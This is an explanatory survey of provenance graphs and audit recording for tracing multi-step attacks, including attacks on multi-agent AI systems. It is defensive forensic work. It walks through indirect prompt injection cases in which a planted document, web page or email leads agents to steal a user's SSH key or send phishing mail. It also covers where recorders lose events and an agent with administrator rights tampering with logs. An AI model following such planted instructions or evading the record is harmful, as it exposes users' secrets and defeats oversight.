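# Provenance graphs and the causal reconstruction of multi-step attacks, including those by AI agents

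## From single system events to an attack chain

A provenance graph represents a computer's past activity as a network of possible causes and effects. Its nodes are running programs, files and network connections, and its links are recorded operations, such as one program starting another, reading a file, or sending data to an address. An investigator can start from a suspicious event and follow the links back to everything earlier that could have influenced it (backward tracing), or start from an origin and follow them forward to everything it could have influenced (forward tracing). Security researchers have built these graphs since 2003 to work out how break-ins happened. They later began using them to detect break-ins as well, because many serious attacks consist of steps that look harmless one at a time. Papers from 2026 apply the method to AI agents, which are programs in which a language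 model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a command line.

### What the operating system records

A process is a running program. Starting the same program twice creates two processes, each with its own memory. A process can calculate on its own, but to open a file, start another process or send data over a network, it must make a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system. This makes the kernel a good place to observe a machine. A file is stored data that outlasts the process that wrote it, so one process can influence another through a file long after the first has ended. A network connection links a process to an address on another machine, and the local kernel has no record of what happens beyond that address.

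An audit log is the operating system's running record of such operations. Linux can keep one with the Linux Audit Subsystem, and Windows with Event Tracing for Windows. Inam, Chen and colleagues explain in *SoK: History is a Vast Early Warning System*, a survey of the field, that these frameworks monitor how subjects (processes) access objects (such as files and network sockets), and that a well-configured log holds enough to establish what happened and who caused it. The log matters most when attackers get past protections such as passwords and permissions. Some stay for weeks or months, and defenders then depend on what the machine recorded. Reading the log by hand is slow and error-prone, and it takes long database queries to match one entry to the next.

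### From log entries to a graph

Wei, Shen and colleagues, in *Poster: Abstracting and Tracking Semantic Flow among Agents for Threat Detection*, a short conference paper, write each event as a tuple

e = (s, r, o, t),

where s is the subject that acts (in a system log, a process), r the operation, o the object of the operation and t the time. "Process 412 wrote to report.txt at 09:15" is a complete event in this sense.

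Many events form a directed graph G = (V, E). *PIDSMAKER* (Bilot, Jiang and Pasquier, 2026), which presents a software framework for comparing detection systems, defines V as the set of system entities, such as processes, files and network sockets, and E as the set of interactions between them. Nodes and edges have attributes. A process node may include the path of its program and the command that started it, while an edge normally includes the type of system call and a timestamp.

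Separate events join into paths because they share entities. *APT-MCL*, a 2026 paper on detecting long-running intrusions, uses a unique identifier for each entity and merges the object of one event with the subject of another into a single node when their identifiers match. The same merging connects a process that writes a file to a process that later reads it. Two events can be directly connected in the graph even if they are weeks and millions of lines apart in the log.

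An edge should point in the direction of influence, which is not always from the subject of an event to its object. When a process writes a file, influence runs from subject to object. When a process reads a file, the process is still the subject, but the edge should point from the file to the process because the data move that way. Some published graphs convey the same information with all the arrows reversed, so that they point from effect to cause, and use labels such as "was triggered by".

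A path is a sequence of edges in which each edge starts at the node where the previous one ended and happens no earlier than it. The order in time matters because a process that first reads data at one o'clock cannot have passed it on in a write at noon. An attack chain is the connected sequence of events by which an attack reaches its goal, and it may have several branches that meet.

### AI agents and their traces

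An AI agent acts on a computer through ordinary processes. If the model's reply contains a command, the surrounding software starts a process to run it, and the kernel handles that process like any other. So an agent's actions can appear in an audit log even though the log has no entry for "agent".

The software around the model usually keeps a second record, the agent trace. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say that it includes the instructions, the documents retrieved, the tool calls and their outputs, memory operations, the messages between agents and the final response. They distinguish the trace from its provenance, which is the typed relations among the recorded items, such as which document supported a claim or which tool output led to an action. They also arrange these relations as a graph, with reasoning steps and tool calls among its nodes, so "provenance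 graph" has a second meaning in the literature on agents, besides the older one of a graph of system events.

The two records are complementary. An audit log may show which process wrote to a script at 10:02, while the trace may show that one agent had asked another to make the change, and in what words. Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems* that system-level provenance does not capture agents' roles, their messages to each other, their tool requests or the intent that one agent delegates to another.

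### The config.pdf example

Wei and colleagues illustrate their method, a system named MAScope that combines the two kinds of record, with a small attack on a team of agents. A planning agent splits a user's request into three jobs. A web agent downloads a configuration document, config.pdf, from an outside source. A code agent reads the document and updates a local script, sqldump.sh. An executor agent runs the script. The updated script contains added code, unrelated to the request, that reads the user's private SSH key and sends it to an outside server. (SSH is the standard way to log in to another machine remotely, and the private key, in a file named id_rsa, lets whoever holds it log in as the user.)

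The table below shows this story as eight system events. The main steps follow the poster's order, but the process names, clock times and network addresses are illustrative. The three agents act through the processes web-proc, code-proc and exec-proc, and dump-proc is the shell that runs the script.

| Event | Time | Subject | Operation | Object | Direction of possible influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
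| e1 | 10:00:05 | web-proc | receive | 203.0.113.10 | 203.0.113.10 → web-proc |
| e2 | 10:00:06 | web-proc | write | config.pdf | web-proc → config.pdf |
| e3 | 10:02:10 | code-proc | read | config.pdf | config.pdf → code-proc |
| e4 | 10:02:40 | code-proc | write | sqldump.sh | code-proc → sqldump.sh |
| e5 | 10:05:00 | exec-proc | start | dump-proc | exec-proc → dump-proc |
| e6 | 10:05:01 | dump-proc | read | sqldump.sh | sqldump.sh → dump-proc |
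| e7 | 10:05:02 | dump-proc | read | id_rsa | id_rsa → dump-proc |
| e8 | 10:05:04 | dump-proc | send | 198.51.100.7 | dump-proc → 198.51.100.7 |

Each of these events is routine on its own. Programs often download PDFs. Coding agents are meant to read documents and edit scripts, and the executor is meant to run the script. A backup of the user's home folder reads id_rsa, as does the SSH program when the user logs in somewhere with that key. A cautious administrator might still want an alert for this read, which seems the most sensitive of the eight events. Outgoing connections like e8 are constant on a machine connected to the internet. Even e7 and e8 together are not enough to identify an attack, since a legitimate remote login also involves reading a key and then contacting an outside address.

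Merging the shared entities gives a graph of nine nodes and eight edges, and in the graph the events look different. One path runs from end to end:

203.0.113.10 → web-proc → config.pdf → code-proc → sqldump.sh → dump-proc → 198.51.100.7

The private key enters this path at dump-proc, two seconds before data leave for the second outside address. Exec-proc joins at the same point because it started the script. The whole graph shows that a document from the internet could have influenced a script, which opened a private key and then contacted an address that was not part of the user's request. This account depends on several rows of the table and on their order. If code-proc had read config.pdf at 10:03:00, after it had finished writing the script, the path would no longer link the document to the script, and the download would not be part of the explanation.

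Cai and colleagues, from the same research group, staged a variant that replaces the PDF with a web page. The page contains hidden instructions, which the agents follow as if they came from the user. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The later events are almost the same: a script named sqldump.sh, a shell that reads an SSH key, and a connection to an outside address.

Attacks made up of ordinary-looking steps are older than AI agents. Han, Pasquier and Seltzer (2018), in *Provenance-based Intrusion Detection*, describe an insider who wants to steal documents from a server under his control. He installs a script that finds and collects them, then has to copy them to another machine or an external drive. The system may allow each of these actions on its own, and the theft becomes visible when an analyst connects the collecting with the copying. Cai and colleagues describe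 a version with AI agents, in which an instruction planted in an incoming email leads one agent to look up staff addresses in a database and another to send phishing messages to those staff from inside the company. The database query and the internal emails each resemble normal office work. Researchers constructed these examples as illustrations, so they show that harmful chains of ordinary steps can occur, but not how often real attacks take that form.

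### Where the idea came from

Database researchers were the first to ask where a piece of data came from, a problem they called data lineage. A data warehouse combines figures from many source databases into summary tables, and a user who doubts a figure will want to know its source. Cui and Widom's *Practical Lineage Tracing in Data Warehouses* gave an algorithm that finds the source items that produced a given item in such a table. Computational scientists similarly used provenance to track how a result was produced.

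BackTracker brought the question to intrusion forensics in 2003. It starts from one sign of a break-in, such as an altered file, and works backward through the machine's events. The item in doubt was now a system file, and its "sources" were the processes, files and connections that could have affected it. Inam and colleagues credit BackTracker as the first demonstration of using data provenance to investigate intrusions. Three years later, *Provenance-Aware Storage Systems* (Muniswamy-Reddy, Holland and colleagues, 2006) defined provenance as "the complete history or ancestry of an item" and described a storage system that collects it automatically. Earlier practice relied on people to annotate their data in a separate database.

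Inam and colleagues counted as many papers on system auditing at the notable conferences in 2018 alone as in all the years from 2004 to 2014. By then, researchers had also widened their aim from explaining intrusions already noticed to detecting them as well.

### The argument in five premises

Han and colleagues argue that detection from provenance should work because an intrusion helps the attacker only if its effects propagate. The entry point may be a single, isolated event, but the propagation forms a chain of dependencies in the graph. They even claim that the graph of an intrusion must differ from the graph of legitimate activity, provided the recorder covers every route by which information can flow through the kernel.

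An AI agent with permission to use the machine is a harder case than an outside intruder because it does not need to break in. The claim that provenance graphs can expose a harmful multi-step plan by such an agent depends on five premises, each of which could be false even if the others are true.

1. The harmful steps leave recorded events. If dump-proc could obtain the private key by some route that the recorder does not cover, e7 would be missing, and the remaining seven events would describe a script that made a network connection.

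2. The edges track real influence. The edge from config.pdf to code-proc has to mean that the document affected what code-proc went on to write. If it means only that code-proc had the document open at some earlier time, the path from the download to the script may be a coincidence.

3. Investigators can cut the graph to a readable size. The example has eight edges because everything else on the machine is absent from it. Bilot and colleagues put real graphs in production at millions of nodes and edges, and someone, or some program, has to find the eight among them without throwing one away.

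4. An analyst or a detector can tell a harmful chain from harmless work. A developer might download a vendor's manual, edit a deployment script accordingly and run it, and the script might use an SSH key to reach an outside server. The resulting graph would have nearly the same shape as the attack.

5. Investigators can tie the chain to an agent's decision. The eight events lead back to code-proc and its edit of sqldump.sh at 10:02:40. They do not include the model's reply that called for the edit, the text that prompted the reply, or the planning agent's part in it, and without these an investigator knows which process did the harm but not which agent chose it, or why.

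## What a whole-system record captures and what it misses

The first premise was that the harmful steps leave recorded events. This is reasonable on an intact machine, since all file and network access goes through the kernel. Whole-system provenance therefore uses a recorder within or beneath the operating system to log the activity of every process, including those nobody thought to watch. In practice, several well-known recorders have lost most of their events under heavy load, and many of the events they did record lacked the details an investigator needs to connect them.

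### Where the recorder sits

Muniswamy-Reddy and colleagues built their 2006 system, PASS, into the Linux kernel and its file system. The command "sort a > b", for example, sorts file a and stores the result as file b. When the sorting process read file a, PASS attached a reference to that file to the process, and when the process wrote to file b, PASS added all the process's references to file b. The history of file b then included the program, its arguments and settings, the kernel version and every file the process had read. The results sometimes surprised the developers. For example, /bin/mount, the program that attaches disks, appeared in the history of files they had only sorted, because a standard library had read a table that mount had written.

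PASS recorded less about data from elsewhere. Its developers used the term "opaque provenance" for history that the system cannot observe, such as the history of a file from another computer, and their prototype did not yet create provenance for files sent over a network. In the config.pdf example, the document's history would probably have begun at web-proc, with no outside address before it.

Later recorders used the Linux Security Modules framework (LSM), a set of kernel checkpoints, called hooks, where security software can allow or refuse an access. Pohly, McLaughlin and colleagues used it in *Hi-Fi* (2012). Bates, Butler and Moyer, in *Linux Provenance Modules* (2014), observed that mainstream operating systems had still not adopted automatic provenance collection, partly because developers of provenance systems had not agreed on one general solution. Their own system, LPM, succeeded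 Hi-Fi, and they published a fuller account of it in 2015.

*Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (Pasquier, Moyer and colleagues, 2017) presents CamFlow, which also uses the LSM hooks. CamFlow runs after any other security module so that it does not record accesses another module has blocked. LSM had no suitable hook for outgoing network packets, so CamFlow relies on NetFilter, the kernel's packet-filtering facility, for those. Han and colleagues, who also worked on CamFlow, prefer hooks to ordinary audit logs because it is harder to ensure that a graph rebuilt afterwards from a flat log is complete or correct.

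A recorder that runs only on an obsolete kernel is of little use to an investigator. The PASS and LPM developers wanted to port their systems to newer kernels but never did. PASS changed 87 existing kernel files and LPM changed 74. CamFlow changed 9, and its developers ported it to several kernel versions in a few hours of work.

The Linux Audit Subsystem avoids that problem because it comes with the kernel. It logs whichever system calls an administrator selects. TRACE, a recorder that uses the subsystem, covered 47 calls at first and 66 four years later (Irshad, Ciocarlie and colleagues, *TRACE*, 2021). The entries include each call's arguments but not the data that a process reads or writes. For e8 in the example, an investigator would learn how many bytes dump-proc sent to 198.51.100.7 but would have to infer that they were the private key.

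Newer recorders use eBPF, a Linux facility for running small verified programs inside the kernel. Before loading such a program, the kernel checks that it will finish and that it uses memory safely, so a faulty recorder should not crash the machine. In *eAudit* (2024), Sekar, Kimm and Aich attached eBPF programs to the entry and exit points of 80 system calls. The system in *Secure Namespaced Kernel Audit for Containers* attaches them to the LSM hooks instead. Sekar and colleagues avoided those hooks because some Linux distributions, including Ubuntu, require users to rebuild the kernel to use them. Microsoft has also switched to eBPF, which replaced the Linux audit daemon as a supplementary source of events for Defender on Linux.

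On Windows, Event Tracing for Windows provides a comparable stream of events with low overhead, and a recorder can query the kernel for more details about the processes and files involved.

### What recording costs, and what gets lost

Developers usually report the cost of recording as the extra time a workload takes.

| Recorder | Workload | Extra time | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASS (2006) | Building the Linux kernel | 10.5% | Muniswamy-Reddy and colleagues |
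| PASS (2006) | Creating 2,500 small files | 232% | Muniswamy-Reddy and colleagues |
| Hi-Fi (2012) | A representative workload | 3% | Pohly and colleagues |
| CamFlow (2017) | Building the Linux kernel | 2% | Pasquier and colleagues |
| CamFlow (2017) | Postmark, a simulated mail server | 11% | Pasquier and colleagues |
| eAudit (2024) | Average over seven benchmarks | about 18% | Sekar and colleagues |

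The machines ranged from a 500 MHz Pentium III to a 12-core processor, so the table can't be used to rank the systems. Pasquier and colleagues put CamFlow's performance in the same order of magnitude as the published figures for PASS, Hi-Fi and LPM. The worst figure, for PASS, comes from a test that does little except create files. A biologist's protein search took 315 seconds with PASS and 309 without it.

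A more serious problem is that a recorder can appear to have low overhead because it is discarding events. Sekar and colleagues ran the Postmark benchmark at full speed under CamFlow and compared the log with the number of files that Postmark was known to create and delete. The slowdown roughly matched the one CamFlow's developers had published, but about 66% of those events were missing from the log. CamFlow captured everything only after the researchers slowed Postmark down sixteenfold. Sysdig, a popular monitoring tool, needed a slowdown of about threefold to do the same. The Linux audit daemon lost nothing, but made the benchmark take about eight times as long. All the tests come from the developers of a competing system. The comparison also somewhat favours sysdig and the audit daemon, since only CamFlow ran inside a virtual machine, though a gap this large is hard to attribute to that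 difference.

Their own system, eAudit, reduces the cost mainly by handling events in batches. An eBPF program first collects event records in a small buffer that belongs to one processor core. When the buffer holds p records, the program moves them to a larger shared buffer, which takes time t_q. After every w such moves it wakes the process that writes the log, which takes time t_s. The buffering cost of each event is therefore

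t_q/p + t_s/(w·p).

On the 12-core machine, t_q was about 0.8 microseconds and t_s about 2.9. Without batches (p = w = 1), each event takes 3.7 microseconds, which is too slow for a machine that makes millions of system calls a second. With the default settings, p = 100 and w = 8, this falls to about 0.01 microseconds, but records stay in memory longer before they reach the log.

In the developers' tests, eAudit lost no events, even at about 17 million system calls a second. Its log-writing process used 3.1% as much processor time as the benchmarks did. This is lower than the 18% in the table because it excludes the time that the benchmarks themselves lose. Three of the seven benchmarks are designed to make system calls as fast as the machine allows. Without them, the average slowdown was 5.8%, which is probably closer to the slowdown on an ordinary server. Sekar and colleagues did not test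 machines with more than a dozen cores, and they expect that larger machines might need further design changes.

### Completeness, order and identity

A record is complete if it has an entry for every event of the kinds it covers and each entry identifies the entities that took part. Its order is correct if each event appears before any event it could have influenced. Identity is stable if each entity keeps one identifier throughout the record and no other entity ever receives it.

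Losing a single event can hide the origin of an attack. Suppose the config.pdf example is missing one of its eight events, e4, in which code-proc writes to sqldump.sh. A backward trace from e8 then reaches the script and stops. The investigator still learns that the script read the private key and contacted an outside address, but cannot link the script to code-proc or to the downloaded document.

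Longer paths are more likely to break. The path from the first outside address to the second has six edges. If a recorder lost 66% of events at random, the chance of keeping all six would be 0.34⁶, or about 0.15%. At a loss of 1%, the path would still break about 6% of the time. Real losses tend to come in bursts when a machine is busy, so these figures are only illustrations, but they suggest that long paths are reliable only when the loss is very low.

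Reused identifiers can also create false paths in the graph. Linux may reuse a process's number after that process ends. Suppose code-proc was process 412 and ended at 10:03, and a mail program started as process 412 at 10:20. A recorder that identified processes only by number would merge the two into one node, and the graph would link config.pdf to every address the mail program contacted. The opposite mistake, giving one object two identifiers, breaks a path even when every event is present.

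CamFlow identifies each object by combining an identifier for the object with identifiers for the machine and for the period since the machine last started. It also creates a new version of an object whenever information flows into it. If a program reads file a and then writes to it, the write creates a second version of a that depends on the first, so the graph never implies that a file was its own ancestor.

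The order of events is hard to determine because a modern processor has several cores, each with its own clock. Kimm, Mishra and Sekar report in *Minding the Gap* that these clocks can disagree by hundreds of nanoseconds or more, and that some logs give times only to the millisecond. This imprecision doesn't matter for e3 and e4, which are 30 seconds apart, but it matters a great deal when one process starts another, because the new process may begin to act on one core before its creation is logged on another.

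### Errors in the DARPA recordings

Kimm and colleagues wrote their paper for a February 2026 workshop after repeatedly running into such faults in public data from Transparent Computing, a programme in which DARPA, the US military's research agency, had attacks staged on monitored machines. They looked mainly at the TRACE recording from the last round of exercises, Engagement 5, because it was the most complete they had seen from the programme. The programme's other recordings are therefore likely to be worse.

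In this recording they found 158,850 files and 11,600 processes that appeared in events without the information needed to identify them. About 2.85 million files, over 75% of all files in the recording, had no operations, and around 90% of those were pipes. A pipe passes data from one process to another, and it is odd for a program to open one and never use it. A further 87,313 pipes had only readers or only writers.

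The recording also contained false connections. A terminal device passes a user's typing to programs and displays what they print, and the two directions are separate. If the graph represents the device as one node, a program that printed to it in the morning appears to have influenced what another user's program read from it in the afternoon. Kimm and colleagues estimate that such devices account for about 4 billion of the trillions of possible paths in the graph. That is a small share, but an investigator who follows one of these paths may waste hours. The researchers also saw many events out of order, such as activity by a process after its recorded exit, but did not count them.

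Most of these faults have ordinary causes. If recording begins after a machine has started, the log doesn't show how the processes already running were created or when they opened the files they are using. Later entries refer to an open file only by its descriptor, a small number valid only within one process. Programs can copy and renumber descriptors, and a recorder that misses one such change may give the two ends of a pipe different names.

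Improv, which Kimm and colleagues built on top of eAudit, fills these gaps while the machine is still running. When an entry lacks a file's name or a process's parent, Improv looks it up in the information the kernel publishes about current activity. It identifies each file, pipe or socket by a number derived from the kernel's data on the object, so the identifier stays the same when a program renumbers its descriptors. It gives the input and output sides of terminals separate names. A counter shared by all the cores numbers the events in order, and Improv waits for the record of a process's creation before adding the process to the graph.

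The table shows what eAudit left unresolved when it ran without these repairs. The first test runs operations that tend to cause such gaps, and the others search for files, serve web pages and query a database.

| Test | Unidentified processes | Unidentified files, pipes and sockets | Events out of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic file operations | 75 of 190 | 91 of 2,561 | 1,560 of 52,000 |
| find | 70 of 109 | about 4,500 of 376,000 | 1.4 million of 34.06 million |
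| httperf | 56 of 90 | 30 of 2,209 | 412,000 of 20.6 million |
| redis | 56 of 91 | 229 of 2,821 | 405,000 of 8.1 million |

Improv reduced every figure to zero except one in the find test, where five short-lived objects disappeared before Improv could look them up. The average slowdown of the benchmarks rose only from 16.6% to 17.4%. Recording used 5.5% as much processor time as the benchmarks themselves, up from 3.1%.

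eAudit had lost no events in its developers' tests, yet it could not identify more than 60% of the processes in three of these four. Counting events is evidently a poor measure of completeness. The results for Improv come from four tests on one machine, and they count the gaps that Improv filled without checking the details against an independent record. Improv also cannot repair the DARPA recordings, because its lookups need the machine to be running. All 13 datasets in Bilot and colleagues' comparison framework come from Transparent Computing or its successor, OpTC, so detectors tested on them may inherit such faults.

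### What an investigator has to trust

The trusted computing base consists of the components that must work correctly for the record to be trustworthy, usually the kernel, the recorder and the log store. If an attacker gains control of the kernel, the entries it produces from then on are unreliable. Improv's repairs would not help, because they depend on the kernel's data being correct. Kimm and colleagues note that this limit applies to every recorder that runs on the machine it records.

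Earlier entries may remain useful if copies have already reached a protected machine, so the delay between an event and its safe storage matters. In single-core tests, Sekar and colleagues found that an average of about 35,000 records were waiting in memory under sysdig, compared with 426 under eAudit. eAudit also sends the events most relevant to security, such as the start of a program, ahead of routine reads and writes.

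Another approach is to move part of the trust outside the kernel. *A Hypervisor Level Provenance System to Reconstruct Attack Story* (2018) describes a recorder in the hypervisor, the layer of software that runs whole operating systems as guests. A compromised guest kernel does not control this recorder, but the investigator has to trust the hypervisor. Pasquier and colleagues suggest using a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that can store fingerprints of the software a machine has loaded. Another computer can compare these with known good values. A match is evidence that the right kernel and recorder started, though someone could have altered them in memory afterwards.

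Tamper-evident logging lets an investigator detect changes made to log entries after they were written. The logger uses a secret key to compute a cryptographic code over each batch of entries, and anyone who later changes or removes an entry without the key leaves a mismatch. Custos, a system that Paccagnella and colleagues published in 2020, keeps the key in a protected area of the processor that even the kernel cannot read, and has the machines on a network check one another's logs. The code cannot be used to restore missing entries. It also cannot show that an entry was true, since a compromised kernel could have supplied a false one before the logger computed the code.

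An AI agent with ordinary user permissions does not normally control the kernel, so the record of its actions is more reliable than the record of an intruder who has taken over the whole machine. An agent with administrator rights may be able to tamper with the record, so at least the log store should be on a machine where the agent has no rights.

### The agent's own account

The agent trace is weaker evidence because the application under investigation writes it. In the config.pdf example, the trace would show that the executor agent called a tool to run sqldump.sh, and any output the tool returned. It would probably not show that the script read id_rsa, because nothing required the script to report it. The kernel's record includes e7 regardless of which program was responsible. Sekar and colleagues argue more generally that no application log covers what malware does, or what an attacker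 does in a remote login session.

However, the trace can be more precise about what happens inside the application. Pasquier and colleagues describe scientific software that reads several files and produces several figures. The software can record which file went into which figure, whereas the system's record links every figure to all the files read so far. CamFlow therefore lets an application add its own log lines to the provenance graph and attaches each line to the version of the process that wrote it. An agent could use this to place a record of a tool call next to the file write that followed, and some newer recorders combine the two kinds of record for agents. The graph would then show which process wrote the line and when, but the line's accuracy would still depend on the agent software.

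Neither record is enough when an agent works through services on other machines, because the local kernel's record stops at the connection. CamFlow can match packets leaving one machine with those arriving at another if both machines run a recorder. If an agent sends an email through an outside provider, the path in the local graph ends at the provider's address, and the agent trace may be the machine's only evidence of the message's contents.

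## What an edge in the graph says about cause

The second premise was that the edges track real influence. An ordinary edge supports only the weaker claim that one entity could have influenced another through an operation that the recorder covers. Whether it did usually depends on what happened inside a process, which a record of system calls doesn't show. Security papers often take the stronger claim for granted. Han and colleagues write that provenance graphs "truthfully reflect the causal relationships" among a system's events, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) define edges as causal dependencies in *MINOS*, a system that uses language models for backward tracing.

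### Four causal claims

"The document led to the change in the script" could mean any of four things.

| Claim | In the config.pdf example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Order | code-proc read the document before it wrote the script | Reliable timestamps |
| Possible influence | Something in the document could have reached the script through code-proc | A path of recorded events in the right order |
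| Data flow | The script contains data copied or computed from the document | A record of how data moved inside code-proc |
| Counterfactual dependence | With a different document, code-proc would have written a different script | A second run with the document changed |

Order is the weakest claim. The download came five minutes before exec-proc started the script, but no path leads from the download to exec-proc. Either of the last two claims, data flow and dependence, can be true without the other. If code-proc checked whether the document contained the word "backup" and then added a fixed line of its own, the script would depend on the document without containing any of its data. If two documents contained the same line and code-proc copied it from the first, data would have flowed from the first document to the script, but the script would have been the same without that document.

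Ji, Lee and colleagues (2017) conclude in *Rain* that system calls reliably establish which files and network addresses a process accessed. System calls do not establish that data from one file reached another. The read and the write on the path from config.pdf to sqldump.sh are therefore well documented, but the connection between them is an assumption.

Cheney (2010), in *Causality and the Semantics of Provenance*, found a similar gap in the Open Provenance Model, a draft standard that described its edges as links from cause to effect. The standard had rules for inferring new edges from existing ones, but no mathematical definition for judging whether the inferences were valid. Cheney used structural causal models, which consist of outside factors U, variables V, and a function F_X for each variable X that computes its value from the others. An intervention, written M[X := x], replaces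 F_X with the fixed value x and leaves the other functions unchanged. In Cheney's example, baking a cake requires batter and a pan. Setting "pan" to false and recomputing the model shows there would have been no cake.

A graph of system events has no such functions. Its edge from config.pdf to code-proc doesn't let us compute what code-proc would have written after reading something else. Tracing also relies on influence carrying over from one link to the next, but counterfactual dependence does not always carry over. Suppose code-proc would have added the malicious code anyway and took only a date from config.pdf, for a comment at the top of the script. The script's text depends on the document, and the theft depends on the script, but the theft does not depend on the document.

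### Tracing backward

BackTracker, the 2003 system that introduced this kind of tracing, identifies possible influence. Its algorithm gives each object in the trace a time limit, after which events affecting that object are no longer relevant.

1. Start the graph with one suspicious object. Its time limit is the earliest time at which the investigator knows that something is wrong with it.
2. Read the log from the latest event to the earliest.
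3. For each event, check whether it could have influenced an object already in the graph by that object's time limit. If not, skip the event.
4. Otherwise, add an edge from the event's source to that object. If the source is new to the graph, set its time limit to the time of the event.
5. Continue to the beginning of the log.

The event times along every resulting path, from cause to effect, are therefore in the order that a path requires:

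t₁ ≤ t₂ ≤ … ≤ tₖ.

With one more event, the config.pdf example can show how the rule excludes events. After code-proc has finished with the script, it reads an unrelated file, notes.txt, at 10:03:30 (event x). The investigator starts from the data sent to 198.51.100.7 at 10:05:04.

| Event | Time | Possible influence | Result | New object's time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | Add 198.51.100.7 | 10:05:04 |
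| e8 | 10:05:04 | dump-proc → 198.51.100.7 | Add dump-proc | 10:05:04 |
| e7 | 10:05:02 | id_rsa → dump-proc | Add id_rsa | 10:05:02 |
| e6 | 10:05:01 | sqldump.sh → dump-proc | Add sqldump.sh | 10:05:01 |
| e5 | 10:05:00 | exec-proc → dump-proc | Add exec-proc | 10:05:00 |
| x | 10:03:30 | notes.txt → code-proc | Skip | – |
| e4 | 10:02:40 | code-proc → sqldump.sh | Add code-proc | 10:02:40 |
| e3 | 10:02:10 | config.pdf → code-proc | Add config.pdf | 10:02:10 |
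| e2 | 10:00:06 | web-proc → config.pdf | Add web-proc | 10:00:06 |
| e1 | 10:00:05 | 203.0.113.10 → web-proc | Add 203.0.113.10 | 10:00:05 |

The algorithm skips x because code-proc is not yet in the graph. Code-proc enters at e4 with a time limit of 10:02:40, so anything it read at 10:03:30 came 50 seconds too late to affect the script. An investigator who ignored the times would have added notes.txt to the history of the theft.

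Some operations last for an interval. A program can map a file into its memory and then read it without any further system calls, so BackTracker treats the mapping as one event that lasts until the process exits. Suppose an event from P to O lasts from time a to time b, and O has time limit L. If a < L, the algorithm adds P with the time limit min(L, b). If code-proc had mapped config.pdf at 10:02:10 and exited at 10:04:00, the document's time limit would be 10:02:40 instead of 10:02:10. The trace would then include a process that changed the document at 10:02:30.

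BackTracker counts an operation as influence only if an attacker can easily use it to control something. Writing to a file and starting a process count, but weaker operations, such as adding a name to a directory, do not. Otherwise, a program that listed /tmp would depend on every process that had ever created, renamed or deleted a file there.

Backward tracing was tested on a honeypot, a machine set up to attract attackers. The 24-hour log for one attack in March 2003 contained 155,344 objects and about 1.2 million events. Tracing backward from an altered login program reduced this to 5,281 objects and 9,825 events, and filters reduced it further to 24 objects and 28 events. One filter hides files that processes read but never wrote to during the period. This is safe when the aim is to find how an attacker got in, but in the config.pdf example it would hide id_rsa, the file the attacker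 wanted.

### Tracing forward

Forward tracing processes the log from the earliest event onward and assigns each object the earliest time at which the origin could have influenced it. An event extends the trace if its source is already included and the event happens no earlier than the time assigned to that source.

The forward trace from the download reaches web-proc at 10:00:05, config.pdf at 10:00:06, code-proc at 10:02:10, sqldump.sh at 10:02:40, dump-proc at 10:05:01 and 198.51.100.7 at 10:05:04. It does not include exec-proc, notes.txt or id_rsa. The download could have caused the script to read the private key, but it did not affect the key file. An investigator who traced only forward would find the suspicious transmission but miss its probable contents. Keeping only the objects that appear in both the forward and backward traces is a natural way to connect a known origin to a known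 effect, but it would also remove the key.

BackTracker's developers expected forward traces to grow faster than backward ones. If an intruder changes the password file, every user who logs in afterwards reads that file. The trace then spreads to every file those users modify. An intruder can also enlarge the trace by touching every file on the system. Backward traces can become too large as well, particularly when they pass through a long-running process.

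### Where possible influence misleads

A process may read a file and ignore it. The main example in Ji and colleagues' paper is based on StrongPity, a 2016 attack. In it, a compromised Firefox extension reads several confidential files and sends data to the attacker. Every file that Firefox read before the transmission has a valid path to the attacker's address, so the graph cannot show which ones leaked. With a finer analysis, the researchers found that only one file, ctct1.csv, had been sent. The other paths correctly showed possible influence, but a company that treated them as evidence of theft would have greatly overestimated its losses.

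Influence can also pass through unrecorded channels. An intruder can steal a password in one session, send it home and log in with it a week later. A backward trace from the second session shows that someone used the password, but it stops at the login because the intruder's knowledge of the password is not an event on the machine. Programs can also signal to each other through timing, for example when one keeps the processor busy and another measures the delay. The absence of a path is therefore evidence only against influence through recorded channels, and only if the record of those channels is complete.

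Causes can also pass through people without being recorded. In the honeypot attack, the intruder downloaded a program but did not run it. One of BackTracker's developers noticed the suspicious file and ran it out of curiosity, and it replaced the login program. The trace correctly led from the altered login program back to the intruder's download. It included the developer's login session but not the developer's curiosity, and without that curiosity the login program would not have been replaced at that point.

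Two processes may share a cause without influencing each other. Suppose a program named check-proc reads sqldump.sh at 10:03:00 to look for mistakes and writes a report. Both the report and the theft follow from code-proc's edit. If the same sequence occurred every night, an analyst relying on statistics might conclude that one led to the other. The graph helps prevent this mistake because no path runs between check-proc and dump-proc, and their backward traces meet at the script. "Backtracking Intrusions", which introduced BackTracker, suggests finding the early part of an attack by tracing back from several suspicious objects and keeping what the traces have in common.

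This protection fails when both processes also use a shared file. On the honeypot, every login read and wrote /var/run/utmp, a list of current users, so each session appeared to depend on all earlier ones. The paths through this file satisfied the time rule but almost never mattered to an investigation.

### Following the data

Taint tracking tests for data flow by marking the bytes that a process reads from a chosen source. When an instruction copies a marked byte or computes something from it, the tracker marks the result too. To test whether dump-proc sent the private key, an investigator would mark the bytes from id_rsa and check for marks in the data sent at e8. The test can work even if the script encrypted the key first, since the encrypted data would have been computed from marked bytes.

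According to Ji and colleagues, systems that follow every instruction run 4 to 20 times slower, which makes them impractical for everyday use. *Practical automatic determination of causal relationships in software execution traces*, a Purdue University dissertation, similarly found that existing techniques were either accurate or efficient, but seldom both.

Rain avoids most of the runtime overhead of taint tracking by postponing it. While the machine runs, Rain records its system calls and everything needed to repeat each process exactly, including data received from files and networks, random numbers and the order in which threads ran. After an alert, an investigator traces through the ordinary graph to find the processes that could be involved. Rain rules out any connection in which a process read the input only after writing the output, then replays the remaining processes on another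 machine with taint tracking switched on.

Ji and colleagues tested Rain on a version of the StrongPity example and four attacks from DARPA's Transparent Computing exercises. The table shows the backward traces. A false positive is a link that the coarse graph implies but that does not reflect a real flow.

| Attack | Length of recording | Objects in full graph | After tracing | After replay | False positives before replay | False positives after replay |
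|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongPity example | 3 h 2 min | 19,634 | 3,024 | 342 | 67.0% | 0% |
| Network scan | 2 h 38 min | 12,892 | 2,394 | 198 | 70.3% | 23.4% |
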